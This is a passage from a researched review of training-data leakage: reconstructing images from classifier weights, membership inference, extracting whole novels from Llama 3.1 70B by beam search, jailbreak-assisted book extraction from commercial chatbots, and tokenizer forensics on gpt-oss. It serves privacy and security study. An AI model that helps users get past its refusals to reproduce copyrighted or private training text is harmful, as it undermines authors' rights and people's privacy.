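Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other training sets can satisfy the equations as well as the true one. Their argument uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same hidden units stay switched on. Suppose that two training images have the same label and switch on the same units, and write g(x) for the gradient at image x. Then

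λ₁g(x₁) + λ₂g(x₂) = (λ₁ + λ₂) g(x̄), where x̄ = (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂).

The weighted average x̄ can therefore replace both images, and the equations will still hold. Conversely, an attacker's solution can replace one real image with two invented ones on opposite sides of it, provided they activate the same units and have the same label as the real image.

In a network with one hidden layer, the invented images can be arbitrarily far from the real one if the training images don't span all of pixel space. Each hidden unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training images, so moving an image in a direction at right angles to every training image doesn't change any hidden unit's output, however far it moves. Such directions always exist for 500 images of 3,072 numbers each. The invented images also lie on the margin, so an attacker who knew the margin couldn't use it to rule them out.

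The range penalty in the original attack excludes images that have moved very far, because their pixel values are impossible. It doesn't exclude averages, because the average of two valid images is also valid. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of wrong answers doesn't prove that the search will find them. To test this, they trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, and started the search from spheres of different radii. The reconstructions were worse the further the starting radius was from the true one, but all the runs reached nearly the same final value of the objective, between 330 and 332, so an attacker couldn't have used it to tell the good runs from the bad.

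They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel, and attacked them without the range penalty. With a shift of 0.5, the results vaguely resembled a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the attack failed completely. The pictures looked like averages of several training images, as the argument predicts. Shen and colleagues had a related problem when they ran the original attack on 500 images. The pictures improved at first and then got worse, even though the mismatch in the equations kept falling. To fix this, they split a candidate in two when the search stalled, which improved 21 of the 25 pictures they examined on each of two datasets.

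Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes a network safer, because incorrect reconstructions can lie further from the real training data as the weights approach their limit. Haim and colleagues found that longer training gave better reconstructions. Both can be true, because the set of possible incorrect reconstructions can grow while a search that starts from sensible pixel values gets closer to the correct one.

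Two of the critics then took part in an experiment that partly answers the objection. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) removed every assumption about images from the objective and attacked networks trained with three different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. The optimizers were SGD, which is ordinary gradient descent; Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately; and Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at a time. The table gives the average SSIM of the 30 best reconstructions from networks trained on 500 images.

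| Task | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The images reconstructed from Muon-trained networks were recognizable on all three tasks. Part of Muon's lead over SGD comes from faster training, since the SGD networks needed a million steps to reach a loss that the others reached in ten thousand. When SGD was trained to a very low loss and the attack included a range penalty, the scores on 100 CIFAR-10 images were 0.62 for SGD and 0.70 for Muon. Adam did worst throughout. Under idealized assumptions, its version of the stationarity condition depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs, which leaves far too few constraints to identify the images. Habani and colleagues say this does not formally guarantee privacy.

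They also found that adding several assumptions about images raised Adam's score on the animals-or-vehicles task from 0.14 to 0.24. They attribute the increase to the candidates looking more like photographs in general, without matching any particular one. A similarity score can therefore rise without any more information being recovered from the weights.

"No Prior, No Leakage" is right that the equations alone don't single out the training set, but its title is too strong. For photographs, the prior knowledge needed can be just the range of pixel values, which any attacker knows. That range contains nothing about a particular picture, so the detail in a good reconstruction must come from the weights. The objection is stronger for data whose scale is private, such as laboratory measurements that a hospital has rescaled in its own way. Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret shift to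 the training data to defend against reconstruction, though they concede that an attacker might work out the shift from the model.

### Small classifiers on top of pretrained models

All the networks so far were small and took tiny images. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked a more realistic setup in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. Developers with little data often use a large pretrained image model to convert each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz and colleagues used four of these pretrained models, including CLIP and DINO, with embeddings of 768 numbers. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 500 units and was trained on 100 photographs of either food or wildlife, at 224 by 224 pixels. Nearly all the two-class versions were more than 95% accurate on new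 images.

The attack first recovers embeddings from the small classifier's weights. This is easier than recovering pixels, with roughly 385,000 equations for 76,800 unknowns. It then searches for an image that the pretrained model would convert into the recovered embedding. Many of the resulting pictures clearly resembled particular training photographs, although some matched only in subject. For CLIP, Oz and colleagues had to use an image generator in this second step. The generator produced natural-looking pictures of the right class even when the recovered embedding was poor, so a convincing picture from it is weak evidence of what the training photograph looked like.

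Oz and colleagues also found a way to select good candidates without the training set. Different runs of the search tend to converge on the same real embeddings, while bad candidates scatter. They sorted 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the candidates in each of the 45 largest, and converted only those averages into images, which saved time because each conversion took about half an hour. A hospital that publishes a small classifier trained on a hundred scans should take the result seriously, particularly if it used weight decay. The researchers had little success with classifiers with a single linear layer, which have far fewer weights, and they didn't test models in which the developer had also retrained the large network.

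### From membership inference to reconstruction

The same equations can be used for membership inference, which avoids the search through pixel space. In *ImpMIA* (2025), the attacker supplies a pool of candidate images and looks for those that best satisfy the KKT conditions. The paper describes earlier reconstruction attacks as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

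An attacker who can test membership reliably enough can also reconstruct training items by testing every possible item. Levi and Dagan (2026) prove a version of this for any learning method in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*. In their setting, the attacker designs the data distribution and knows a list of n²/δ candidates from which the n training items come, where δ sets the permitted chance of error. If the test wrongly flags a non-member with probability at most about δ²/n², then with probability close to 1 − δ, every item it flags is a real training item. The expected number of items recovered is proportional to the number the test can detect.

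For 500 training items and δ = 0.01, the list has 25 million candidates and the test may make about four errors per ten billion. A test that wrongly flagged one non-member in a thousand would return about 25,000 false items along with the real ones. The list is also a problem for images, because no attacker can try all of the roughly 10<sup>7398</sup> possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. The theorem is more relevant to records with few possible values, such as identity numbers or short combinations of diagnoses.

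Levi and Dagan prove that for convex learning problems, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, any method that learns accurately on every distribution is vulnerable on some distribution. On that distribution, an efficient attacker can recover a constant fraction of the training set. They construct the data in categories so that the attacker needs to test only one candidate from each, instead of a long list. The distribution is artificial, and its data have far more dimensions than there are training items. The result rules out a general guarantee that accurate learning is safe from reconstruction, but it doesn't show that a particular hospital's model leaks its training data.

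### The distance to language models

None of these attacks comes close to working on a large language model. Llama 3.1 70B would have more than 200 unknowns per equation even if each training token counted as only one unknown, whereas the successful attacks had more equations than unknowns. The equations also wouldn't hold, because developers stop training a language model long before its loss approaches zero, and the weight-decay version of the condition requires training to have converged on a fixed dataset.

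Language models pose further obstacles. They have skip connections, which the theorem excludes, and their tokens are discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust them gradually as it does pixels. Developers have mostly trained these models with variants of Adam, the optimizer that resisted the attack best, although Habani and colleagues note growing use of methods in Muon's family. Refael and colleagues leave language models to future work. However, an attacker can more easily prompt a language model for text it has memorized.

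## Extracting a novel from Llama 3.1 70B

Anyone who has a language model's weights can extract text from it without solving equations, by giving it the start of a passage and calculating how likely it is to produce the rest. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books this way, in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it reproduced almost the whole book from the first few words.

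All 200 books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Cooper and colleagues chose 100 at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure academic books and works by authors who were suing Meta. Nine Llama models from Meta and Pythia 12B from the research group EleutherAI were trained on Books3. The developers of DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B haven't disclosed whether they used it. Microsoft trained the remaining model, Phi 4, mostly on synthetic text, with no whole copyrighted books, so it served as a rough control.

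### Calculating the probability of a passage

The procedure cuts a book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, each starting ten characters after the one before. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 passages. The first 50 tokens of each passage, the prefix, are the prompt. The model would have to reproduce the other 50, the suffix, exactly. Fifty tokens are roughly 150 to 200 characters, so each character of the book falls within about 15 to 20 suffixes. The passages overlap because outsiders don't know where the developer's software cut the text during training, and a model may do well from one starting point and badly from another a few words away.

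One way to test a passage would be to run the prompt thousands of times and count the exact copies. Cooper and colleagues calculated the answer instead, using a measure called probabilistic extraction that Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues had introduced in 2025. It multiplies together the model's probabilities for the 50 tokens of the suffix:

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉).

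Here P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) is the probability of the 51st token, given the 50 before it. Each factor uses the book's own text as context, even where the model would have written something else. The software can therefore run the model once on all 100 tokens and look up the 50 probabilities it needs, without generating any text.

The probabilities depend on how the software picks tokens when it generates text. Cooper and colleagues assumed a common method in which the software picks at random among the 40 most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. If the book's next token is ever outside the top 40, the passage gets a probability of zero.

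A product of 50 numbers shrinks quickly. If the model gives the right token an average probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.6. If the average is 0.9, the result is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005, which means one success in some 200 tries. (The average here is the geometric mean.) One surprising token is enough to spoil a passage: 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.001 give about 0.0006. The chance of at least one exact copy in n tries is

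1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

so a passage with a probability of 0.005 needs about 600 tries for a 95% chance of success.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. That requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token, and ordinary prose that a model has never seen falls far short of the threshold. They checked this by running Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached 0.1%. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no other passage reached even a trillionth of that threshold.

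### Results by book and model

The main result for each book is its coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix. The table gives coverage for six of the books on six of the models.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Phi 4 (14B) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 34.8% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
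| *On Liberty* | 2.4% | 7.9% | 23.1% | 73.1% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9% | 5.1% | 16.2% | 67.3% | 30.6% | 81.2% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 39.4% |
| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| *A Little Life* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The figure for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* understates how much of the novel was extractable, because the Books3 edition includes a foreword and an appendix that Llama 3.1 70B had not memorized. The novel itself was extractable in pieces from beginning to end.

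*A Little Life* is more typical. Even on Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, and the covered text often came from the copyright page. *Knowing Your Value*, by Mika Brzezinski, had zero coverage on all 14 models. *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta, had less than 0.4% coverage on every model at thresholds of 1% and above.

Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from thousands of Books3 titles and could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B, and less from every other model they compared. A developer who reported only that average would describe typical text accurately but omit several novels that the model had memorized almost completely.

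Coverage also depends on the threshold. For *Sorcerer's Stone* on Llama 3.1 70B, it falls from 96.3% to 90.9% if a passage must have a probability of at least 1%, to 75.4% at 10%, and to 43.3% at 50%. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* (2025), a newsletter article about the first version of the study, uses the 50% threshold in its headline. Its figure differs slightly from 43.3% because the number format used to run the model later changed. Mark Lemley, a law professor who co-wrote the study, told the newsletter that he had expected something like one or two percent.

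### The whole book from six tokens

The test gives the model 50 tokens of the real text before every suffix, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone could extract the whole book at once. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Sorcerer's Stone* from a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is the first six tokens of the opening sentence.

The extraction used beam search, which keeps the most likely partial continuations at every step (here, eight) and returns the best one at the end. The software generated 50 tokens at a time, added them to the prompt, and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt consisted entirely of the model's own output. The only intervention came at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop. The software replaced each stop signal with a heading such as "CHAPTER THREE" and continued.

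The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a measure of word-for-word similarity where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The program was about 100 lines of standard code. Because beam search involves no randomness, it produces the same text each time on the same hardware.

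Numbered chapter headings contain none of the story, so the story must have come from the weights. Recovering this book, at least, doesn't require already having the text. The researchers did have it, though, and they compared a handful of settings before choosing one. They describe *Sorcerer's Stone* as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

### Why some books and some models

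Model size is the best-established cause. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B come from the same developer and the same generation, but coverage of *Sorcerer's Stone* was 2.6% for the 8B model and 96.3% for the 70B model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) also found that extraction rises consistently with model size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V1 67B is nearly as large as Qwen 2.5 72B, and its coverage of the same book was 12.0%, compared with 58.2% for Qwen.

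The same earlier research found that extraction rises with the number of times a text appears in the training data. Cooper and colleagues had no count of how often each of these 200 books appeared, so the evidence on repetition is circumstantial. The heavily memorized books are mostly famous. The seven largest models also memorized the same two stretches of *Beloved*, both containing well-known quotations that the researchers found copied widely on the web. But fame doesn't reliably predict memorization. On Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was 2.1% for *Gone Girl* and 2.7% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, compared with 39.4% for *A Game of Thrones*.

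Training choices must also matter, because Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are similar in size and were both trained on Books3, yet gave very different results. It isn't known which of Meta's changes caused the difference. Understanding AI points out that Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Llama 1, and suggests that Meta may have gone through Books3 several times to reach that number. The extra data may instead have included more fan forums, reviews and student essays that quote popular books, or Meta may have changed its training method in a way that accidentally increased memorization.

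Lemley doubts that quotations alone explain the memorization, because they would cluster around a few favorite passages, and the memorized text runs through the whole of *Sorcerer's Stone*. That suggests the data held many complete copies, or that the model trained repeatedly on a few. Cooper and colleagues mention that Meta also used books from LibGen, another pirate library, which could have supplied some of the copies. Testing these explanations separately would require retraining a model with one thing changed at a time, which the study didn't attempt.

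### The tester already has the book

The standard test requires the real text, which limits its use for piracy. A reader who wanted to extract a whole book 50 tokens at a time would need half of the book for the prompts. Each passage might take up to 1,000 tries, and the reader couldn't tell which output was correct. Cooper and colleagues concede that nobody would realistically do this and that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

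The method is still a valid test of what the weights encode, despite this objection. The prefix doesn't contain the next 50 tokens, and if a prefix and a good command of English were enough to predict them, the books from 2025 would have scored as well as the older ones. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to 800, coverage of *Beloved* on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life* stayed at zero, apart from the copyright notice, however long the prefix was. A longer prefix therefore helps extract text the model has memorized without making it reproduce text it never saw.

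This also means the finding about most models and most books applies to prompts of 50 tokens. The table would give a very low figure for how much of *Beloved* is in Llama 3.1 70B.

### Text quoted across the web

A model can memorize a passage from a book without training on that book. Phi 4 is a clear example. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract text from only four small areas of the book. These contained famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

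A successful extraction is therefore good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but weak evidence that a particular file was. This difference doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether the weights contain the text, but someone trying to prove that a developer used Books3 would do better to look at passages that nobody quotes.

### Greedy decoding and near misses

Most earlier studies, and most developers' own reports, used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Each prompt then produces one fixed output, and the tester checks whether it exactly matches the real suffix. This can miss memorized text because picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely passage, and because a single different word counts as a failure.

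*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation of one passage differs slightly from the book, so it counts as a failure under the usual test. But the model has a 14.3% probability of producing the exact text, about one try in seven. The probability rises to at least 35.8% if the greedy version and one other near-copy are also counted.

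Because there are far too many possible near-copies to check them all, the same researchers use beam search to find the most likely ones and add up their probabilities. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability and takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. With OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability rose from zero to over 85%. The exact-match figures for the 200 books are therefore underestimates too.

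### Memorized but out of reach

The 0.1% threshold is cautious, and a lower one would count much more text as memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each book, using a later book by the same author that was published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. They removed quotations of older texts from the later book and used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold. They counted any passage in the older book with a higher probability as memorized.

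By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 31.3% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold. The thresholds are extremely low probabilities, between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. If a passage has a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>, it would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> tries to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

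With a more realistic limit of 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. The rest of the 68.5% is encoded in the weights, in the sense that the model predicts it better than comparable new prose, but repeated sampling would not produce it within that limit. Beam search can sometimes reach unlikely passages with much less computation, so 12.3% is not a firm limit on recovery. The 68.5% is also uncertain, because the threshold depends on the highest-scoring passage in one comparison book, and a different book might have set it higher or lower.

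### Why a chat window is not enough

All these calculations need the probability of the book's next token at each of 50 positions, including positions where the model gives another token a higher probability. A chatbot user sees only the words that the software picked, not their probabilities. Sampling is a poor substitute because reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples, and much smaller probabilities can't feasibly be estimated this way.

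Commercial systems add further obstacles. Developers train chatbots to answer questions and refuse some requests, whereas the models in the book study continue whatever text they receive. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have increasingly restricted access to token probabilities, which some APIs used to provide.

Users can still extract books from such systems, even if they can't measure what remains inside. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered the following shares of *Sorcerer's Stone* from four commercial models:

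| Model | Share recovered | Needed a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

A jailbreak is a prompt altered to get past a model's refusals. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but that is weak evidence about whether its weights contain the second. Across eleven copyrighted books, most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book.

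### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a text with some or all of its tokens masked and fills in the gaps over several steps, in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended probabilistic extraction to these models in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They found that exact copies of training text become more likely as the number of steps increases. When they gave both kinds of model only a prefix, the diffusion models leaked much less personal information than the left-to-right models.

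*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) tested two diffusion models that can fill gaps in text, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Prompting them with the beginning and end of a passage extracted up to three times as many exact passages as using a prefix of the same total length. Wang and Asokan also tested what someone could recover using a copy of the training emails with personal details removed. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the missing email addresses, while a left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9% from prefixes. The left-to-right model outperformed LLaDA when the attack on it also used the text after the gap.

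Wang and Asokan had no access to the original training data, so they fine-tuned the models on the test data. Their figures therefore don't show how much of the original data someone could extract. The amount of training is likely to affect this. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that small diffusion models learned general patterns first and began to copy training text only later, after a number of training steps proportional to the size of the dataset.

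## Clues to training data in the published weights of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, without their training data. The following month a researcher examined one table in those weights and concluded that OpenAI had trained these models and GPT-5 on phrases from Chinese adult websites. The conclusion is probably right for some of the phrases, but only part of the evidence came from the weights. The phrases came from the published vocabulary, and the confirmation came from prompting the models.

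### One row of weights per token

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. To build the list, software starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighboring pieces that is most common in a sample of text. A phrase that is frequent enough in the sample becomes a single token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gpt-oss list has 201,088 tokens and extends GPT-4o's list.

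The model never sees the letters inside a token. It receives the token's number and looks up the matching row in its embedding table, which holds 2,880 weights for each token. The length of a row is

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₈₈₀²).

If a token doesn't occur in a batch of training text, the loss doesn't depend on its row, so the slope for every weight in that row is zero. Only weight decay can then change it. After T steps without the token, the row's length is

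starting length × (1 − step size × decay strength)ᵀ.

For example, with a step size of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, 100,000 steps would shrink the row to 5% of its starting length. Without weight decay, the row keeps its starting length, which is usually small. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) therefore expect untrained tokens to have short rows in either case.

This reasoning applies to tables that the model uses only for input. A model also needs a row for each token to compute its predictions. Every training step changes all of those rows, even for tokens that never occur, because the model has to learn not to predict them. Some models use one table for both jobs, which makes row length a less reliable guide. The gpt-oss models have separate tables. One table with 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers has about 579 million parameters, and OpenAI reports 1.16 billion for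 input and output together, about twice as many.

Land and Bartolo tested the idea on OLMo v1.7 7B, a model with public training data. Row length correlated strongly with the number of times each token appeared in training, over ten orders of magnitude. They also prompted the model to repeat each token, and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. About nine in ten of these under-trained tokens were among the 2% of tokens with the shortest rows.

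### Very short and very long rows

The histogram of row lengths for gpt-oss shows a separate group of about 936 tokens with lengths around 2. Thirteen of them are single bytes, most of which never occur in valid text, and one is a garbled byte sequence. The rest, about 920, are slots that OpenAI reserved for special markers. The group contains no ordinary words or phrases and none of the phrases from adult websites.

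Those phrases are near the high end of the histogram. The English tokens with the longest rows are " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7). Among tokens with non-English characters, those with the longest rows include words in Abkhaz, a Chinese phrase meaning "only fine things here" (212.4), a lottery advertisement (207.7) and what appears to be the name of an adult website (204.5). These rows are about a hundred times as long as the untrained ones, and longer than the rows for most normal words.

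The researcher attributed the short rows to weight decay and suggested that their average length could reveal how many training steps OpenAI took. Calculating that number would require the step size, the decay strength and the starting length. The model card's account of pretraining gives none of these and doesn't name the optimizer. A row of length 2 has weights of about 0.037 on average (2 ÷ √2880), so a model that started with weights of that size and used no decay could produce the same histogram. The short rows are good evidence that training never used those tokens, but they aren't enough to work out the number of steps.

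The long rows are harder to explain. In OLMo, more frequent tokens tend to have longer rows, but Chinese gambling slogans can hardly be more common in OpenAI's data than most English words, so row length in gpt-oss does not measure how often a token appeared. The cause may be an Adam-type optimizer, which can take unusually large steps for tokens that appear only occasionally.

### Checking the phrases against GPT-5

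GPT-5's weights are secret, but its tokenizer is from the same family as gpt-oss's, so the researcher used the published gpt-oss table to find odd tokens to try on GPT-5. A model that can translate a phrase stored as a single token must have been trained on that token, since it can't work out the meaning from the characters. When asked about a token meaning "watch explicit videos for free", GPT-5 correctly identified it as Chinese and related to watching something. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it output a Malayalam word for "people".

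The researcher then took the Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked several OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. The published results cover 49 tokens. GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 of them and wrong all four times on 19. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b was right all four times on 10 and wrong all four times on more than half. Claude 4, which doesn't use OpenAI's tokenizer, translated them all correctly, so the phrases are not hard to understand.

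The row lengths suggest that the tokens the models failed to recognize were in the training data, although the researcher concluded that they probably were not. A token that training never used should have a short row, as the reserved slots do. It seems more likely that these tokens appeared rarely, or only in places that gave no clue to their meaning, such as a bare list.

The models may also have learned some of the phrases from lists on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Tokens that the models recognized tended to have more search hits there, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Some of the hits were spam, and others were lists of strings to block for content moderation, so a model could have learned an adult website's slogan from a file meant to filter it out. The test is good evidence that some of these phrases were in the training data, but it can't show whether OpenAI trained on the websites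 themselves or how much of this kind of text it used.

None of this contradicts the model card, in which OpenAI describes the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI says it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biology, but doesn't list the data's sources. A few spam phrases among trillions of tokens would be consistent with that description and with a filter that mostly worked.

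### A vocabulary is not a training set

The vocabulary alone would have been much weaker evidence. Developers usually build a tokenizer from a smaller, separate sample of text, and many then reuse it for models trained on something else. Land and Bartolo found large differences between models that share a vocabulary:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 |
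| GPT-J 6B | taken from GPT-2 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | taken from GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built on the model's own training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

GPT-J has a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp" because the string was common in the text behind GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-J itself had hardly seen it.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) treats the pornographic and gambling tokens in GPT vocabularies as a sign of significant pollution in the Chinese part of the training data. But it also finds that GPT models can't understand these tokens, which is what one would expect if the pollution was mostly in the tokenizer's sample. For gpt-oss, the row lengths and the successful translations provide the missing evidence that such tokens appeared in the model's training data.

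### Asking Claude what a model was trained on

A language model might notice more in a file of weights than a person with a histogram. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks had learned to do by reading their weights. In one test, Astra had to identify what kind of text a model had trained on, and it was right in all six attempts. In November 2026, Kundu repeated the test in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which failed.

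Kundu trained three small transformers to predict text one character at a time, each on about 30 MB of text. One was trained on Python code, one on English Wikipedia, and one on Japanese literature in the Latin alphabet. Kundu then removed the embedding table and the output layers, which left 7.1 million weights from the four middle layers and nothing to indicate which character was which. Claude could do any arithmetic on these weights in Python, within 40 tool calls, but was not allowed to run the network, or any single layer, on any input, including random numbers. The prompt did not list possible answers.

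Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, five for each model, with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.4. It scored 5 out of 15, the same as giving any one of the three correct answers every time. Its calculations suggested an alphabet of roughly 75 to 100 characters for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the other two, which was a useful clue because code uses many more symbols than prose. Claude argued that the pattern was wrong for code and stayed with English, and it never considered romanized Japanese.

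In the same runs, Claude was much better at figuring out how the models work. Each layer has several attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier characters. A copying head finds an earlier occurrence of the current character and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. Kundu ran the complete models on repeated random text to measure which heads do this, and Claude's answer had included the right one in all 15 runs.

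The three models with different correct answers were the main control because they showed that "English" was a default answer. Kundu also fixed the grading rules before the first run, then checked Claude's code afterward and found no attempt to run a network. Related tests on other small networks included ten untrained ones, and Claude recognized all ten. They also included copies with the hidden units reordered, but Kundu calls this control close to trivial because reordering leaves the same set of numbers in each input row and output column, which is where Claude looks.

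Astra's better result may be real. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra's stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 among three candidates. Still, random guessing among three options would get all six right only once in 729 tries, or once in 27 if the two attempts on each model count as one. The studies used different networks as well as different readers, so they don't show which model is better at reading weights. Claude's alphabet estimates suggest that the middle layers held some of the information Claude needed.

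Claude also gave familiar but wrong answers when it read image classifiers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave it all the weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters, as text and without tools. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on that dataset, but gave the same answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food. It mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one of animal photographs, and interpreted the output for trees as "frog". When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found that the four vehicle outputs belonged together, but it named the classes in their usual order and got all nine pairs it interpreted wrong. Most conditions were run only once, but the results show why a correct dataset name is weak evidence when the dataset is famous.

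### Dataset properties and actual records

Inspecting weights without running the model has mostly revealed properties of a dataset. Claude estimated the correlation between red and green values at 0.93 to 0.95 from one network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and Ahmed measured it at 0.932. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes networks trained to estimate, from the weights of small language models, the mixture of text collections used to train them. The divergence between the estimated and true mixtures was 25% lower than for earlier networks of this kind. Training such a network requires many models with known mixtures, which outsiders don't have for a model like gpt-oss.

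A data mixture is a set of proportions, and no document can be recovered from it. Looking at weights has revealed individual training items only in networks much simpler than gpt-oss, such as the small classifiers of Haim and colleagues, and only in a few first-layer units. Their full attack had to run the network to compute its gradients at candidate images.

The spam phrases in gpt-oss come closest to records of training text, but they are only a few characters long. Anyone could already read them in the tokenizer's public vocabulary, and the lengths of their rows in the embedding table showed only that training had probably used them. A vocabulary can also disclose personal data. Land and Bartolo found usernames and fragments of usernames in GPT-2's. A hospital that builds its own tokenizer from patient notes should therefore search the vocabulary for names before publishing it. Finding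 none would be little evidence about the rest of the model, because a patient's record spans many tokens and each row of the embedding table represents only one.

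## What the difference between two versions of a model reveals

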